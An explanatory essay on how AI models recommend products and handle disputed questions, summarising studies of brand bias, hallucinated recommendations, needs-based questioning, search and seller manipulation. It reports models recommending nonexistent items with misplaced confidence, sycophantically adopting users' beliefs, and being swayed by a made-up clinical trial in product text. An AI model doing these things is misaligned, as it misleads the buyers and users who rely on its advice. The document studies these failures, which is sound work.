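Experiments can separate the effect of a brand's name from the effect of its products' quality, which audits of real brands can't do. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One product in each set had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 10% expected if the name made no difference.

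A small difference in quality removed the bias toward established brands. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand won half the time when its rating was 0.075 stars higher. When the invented brand was clearly better, it won about 97% of the time. The name therefore acted as a tiebreaker. A shopper choosing between identical descriptions might also reasonably pick the company with a track record, though this makes it hard for a new company to get noticed.

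Monaco and colleagues gave four models five real product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. Across 24 questions, that page's average rank fell from 3.21 under its real brand to 3.65 under an invented one. The drop was less than half a place, probably because the pages differed in other ways that the models could use. Another company's famous brand did not help the page significantly more than a little-known real brand.

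### Recommendations that don't exist

Models may also recommend things that don't exist. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four models lists of the last 30 films, toys or local businesses that a person had rated or reviewed, and asked each for ten more. Without search, 0.6% to 2.7% of the suggested films were missing from the catalogue, compared with 11.6% to 38.7% of the businesses and 49.3% to 61.0% of the Amazon toys.

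A suggested toy that is missing from the catalogue may still be real. The results also depend heavily on how researchers match names. In one sample of toy suggestions, researchers matched 93.8% to the catalogue using a common rule, while a person matched 48.9%. Ravikumar used a language model to match the names, after checking it against human judgements.

The gap between films and toys is still large enough to matter. Film titles appear throughout the training text, while a toy's full product name may appear on only a few shopping pages. A laptop's exact model name is probably somewhere in between, so a buyer should check that the model exists before comparing its features.

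The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a recommended item was in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Discarding low-confidence recommendations changed the share of items not in the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points. Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how good their recommendations were, not whether the items were in the catalogue.

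Invented reading suggestions have spread into published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. These references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent.

### Do stated needs change the recommendation?

Models change their recommendations when users state their needs, though often less than one might hope. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 descriptions of people who might want a Craftsman drill and 20 of people who might want an L.L.Bean jacket, without naming either brand. One described a teacher who needed a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school trips.

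| Share of lists that included the brand | Craftsman | L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| Description of the buyer's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Wording from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The last row shows that the models had linked both brands to those marketing phrases. They rarely mentioned L.L.Bean when given an ordinary description of a suitable buyer, much as a model can store a fact and fail to recall it. These are only two brands, and the researchers chose them because the models had left them out. Another brand may have suited the teacher better.

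Descriptions of buyers also modestly weakened the popularity bias in Monaco and colleagues' audit. Without a description, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.98 more answers per hundred. With a description, the increase was between 0.80 and 0.89, and one of the three types of description made no statistically significant difference.

In the app study, asking for security and privacy brought up new options. Five models put Threema, a messaging app, in their top five for keeping up with friends, though none of them had listed it in their top 20 before. But lists based on security and privacy were less consistent, and agreement between models fell from 0.47 to 0.34. The researchers suggest that models agree by default on what is popular and lack reliable knowledge of qualities such as security. Another possible reason is that several apps are equally secure. The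 study did not check whether the new apps were secure and private, so the changed lists show only that the models responded to the request.

### Asking everyone the same questions

If someone doesn't state their needs, a model's reply can include questions about them. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, between 82% and 97% of the replies that recommended a product also included a question. A question helps only if it concerns something the person cares about and the answer affects later replies.

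Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, show how training can fail to produce this behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to ask five questions about how a person wanted a problem explained. The reward came only at the end and depended on how well the final explanation suited the person. On one medical problem, the model asked eight simulated users the same first three questions, about hands-on checking, storytelling and preventing errors. The users had entirely different preferences, and none cared about any of these three things. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions with "I don't have a strong preference", but the model kept to its sequence.

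A single reward at the end doesn't identify which question helped, so the system can settle on a sequence of questions that does acceptably on average. Across four sets of problems, when two users answered a question differently, the trained system changed its next question in only 0% to 28% of cases. On three of the four sets, its explanations suited users less well than explanations based on the average user's preferences, which required no questions.

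Bose and colleagues got better results by first learning which preferences tend to go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, their method infers that the user may want formal definitions and asks about them. It changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases. Its final explanations achieved about 81% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the user's preferences, compared with 69% for the system trained by reinforcement learning. Real people answer less consistently than simulated users, and preferences about explanations may be easier to predict than preferences about laptops.

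### What search adds

Web search can give a model current prices and stock, but in an audit by Monaco and colleagues it did not reduce the bias towards popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it.

One reason may be that a model sometimes chooses brands before it searches. GPT-5.5's first search query already included 45% of the most popular fifth of the travel brands it mentioned, compared with 7% of the least popular fifth. A page found this way can support a choice the model had already made. Search results probably have some influence too, since replies based on similar queries named similar brands.

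Search also exposes a model to pages whose owners want to sell something. A manufacturer's page is a good source for a laptop's weight but a poor one for whether the laptop is the best choice. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, about a third of the websites that AI Overviews displayed as sources belonged to retailers, marketplaces or manufacturers. ChatGPT relied more on editorial and review sites, which made up 57% of its sources. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the sites.

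Sellers can exploit this by making claims that look like evidence. Chu and Hou added marketing text to the description of an invented skincare brand and left everything else equal. When the text included a made-up clinical trial, the invented brand beat the real one 73% of the time. The rate was 55% for Claude Sonnet, 69% for GPT-4o mini and 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the text warned of limited stock, the invented brand won only 12% of the time. When all nine invented brands claimed such evidence, the real brand won 94% of the time, presumably because the claims no longer set any product apart.

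Monaco and colleagues rewrote product pages to sound more fluent or authoritative, or to put the key information first, without changing any facts. The pages moved up by only about 0.02 places. False evidence is therefore a greater risk to buyers than polished writing. Chu and Hou put their text directly in the prompt, so their results don't show how often a search would find such a page or whether other sources would contradict it.

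### Disputed questions

Public policy questions can have the same mixture of parts as the laptop question. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" depends partly on the current rate, which anyone can look up. It also depends on how a rise would affect employment, which economists disagree about, and on how much weight to give higher pay against possible job losses, which is a matter of values.

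Public disagreement alone doesn't make something a judgement question. Some people believe vaccines cause autism, but the evidence has settled that they don't.

A model can respond to a dispute by presenting one view as settled, listing several views or following the asker. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) surveys research that has found all three. By default, models tend to express the moral and cultural values of the United States and of English-speaking Protestant countries in Europe. They also show political leanings. On open-ended questions, current models tend to combine several perspectives in one reply, so different users may get much the same summary. Models can also adopt a user's beliefs or framing, which researchers call sycophancy. The survey doesn't measure how often current chatbots do each.

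A model can adapt its answer to the asker even when the asker hasn't expressed an opinion. Dhingra cites studies in which models gave culturally different answers to the same question when it was asked in different languages.

A model has the strongest reason to give one answer when the evidence is clear and only the public is divided. Listing both sides of the vaccine question would suggest that the evidence is balanced when it isn't. But if experts disagree, a single answer hides the dispute, and a widely used chatbot may give that answer to millions of people.

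Listing several views works better than recommending one when experts disagree or the answer depends on values. It can also introduce people to positions they didn't know to ask about. However, a bare list makes a fringe position look as well supported as a mainstream one, so a good reply should also include the strength of the evidence for each. The model still selects which views to list, and the list may not help someone who needs to make a decision.

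It makes sense for a model to fit its recommendations to a person's goals. A student who cares most about portability should get a light laptop, and someone who cares most about job security can reasonably want advice that reflects that priority. But changing the facts to suit the person is harmful. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a test of whether models give different groups of people the same facts, argues that models should describe objective truths instead of pandering to a person's worldview. Dhingra also warns that recommendations that match a person's preferences too closely can stop them from discovering anything new.

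One reply can use all three approaches. Dhingra gives the example of a question about managing severe chronic pain, where a model should be consistent about drug interactions and safe doses but offer a range of treatments. When asked about the minimum wage, a model could tell every user the same current rate and set out the competing estimates of job losses with the evidence for each. It could then explain which policy each estimate would favour, depending on whether someone cares most about low pay or employment.
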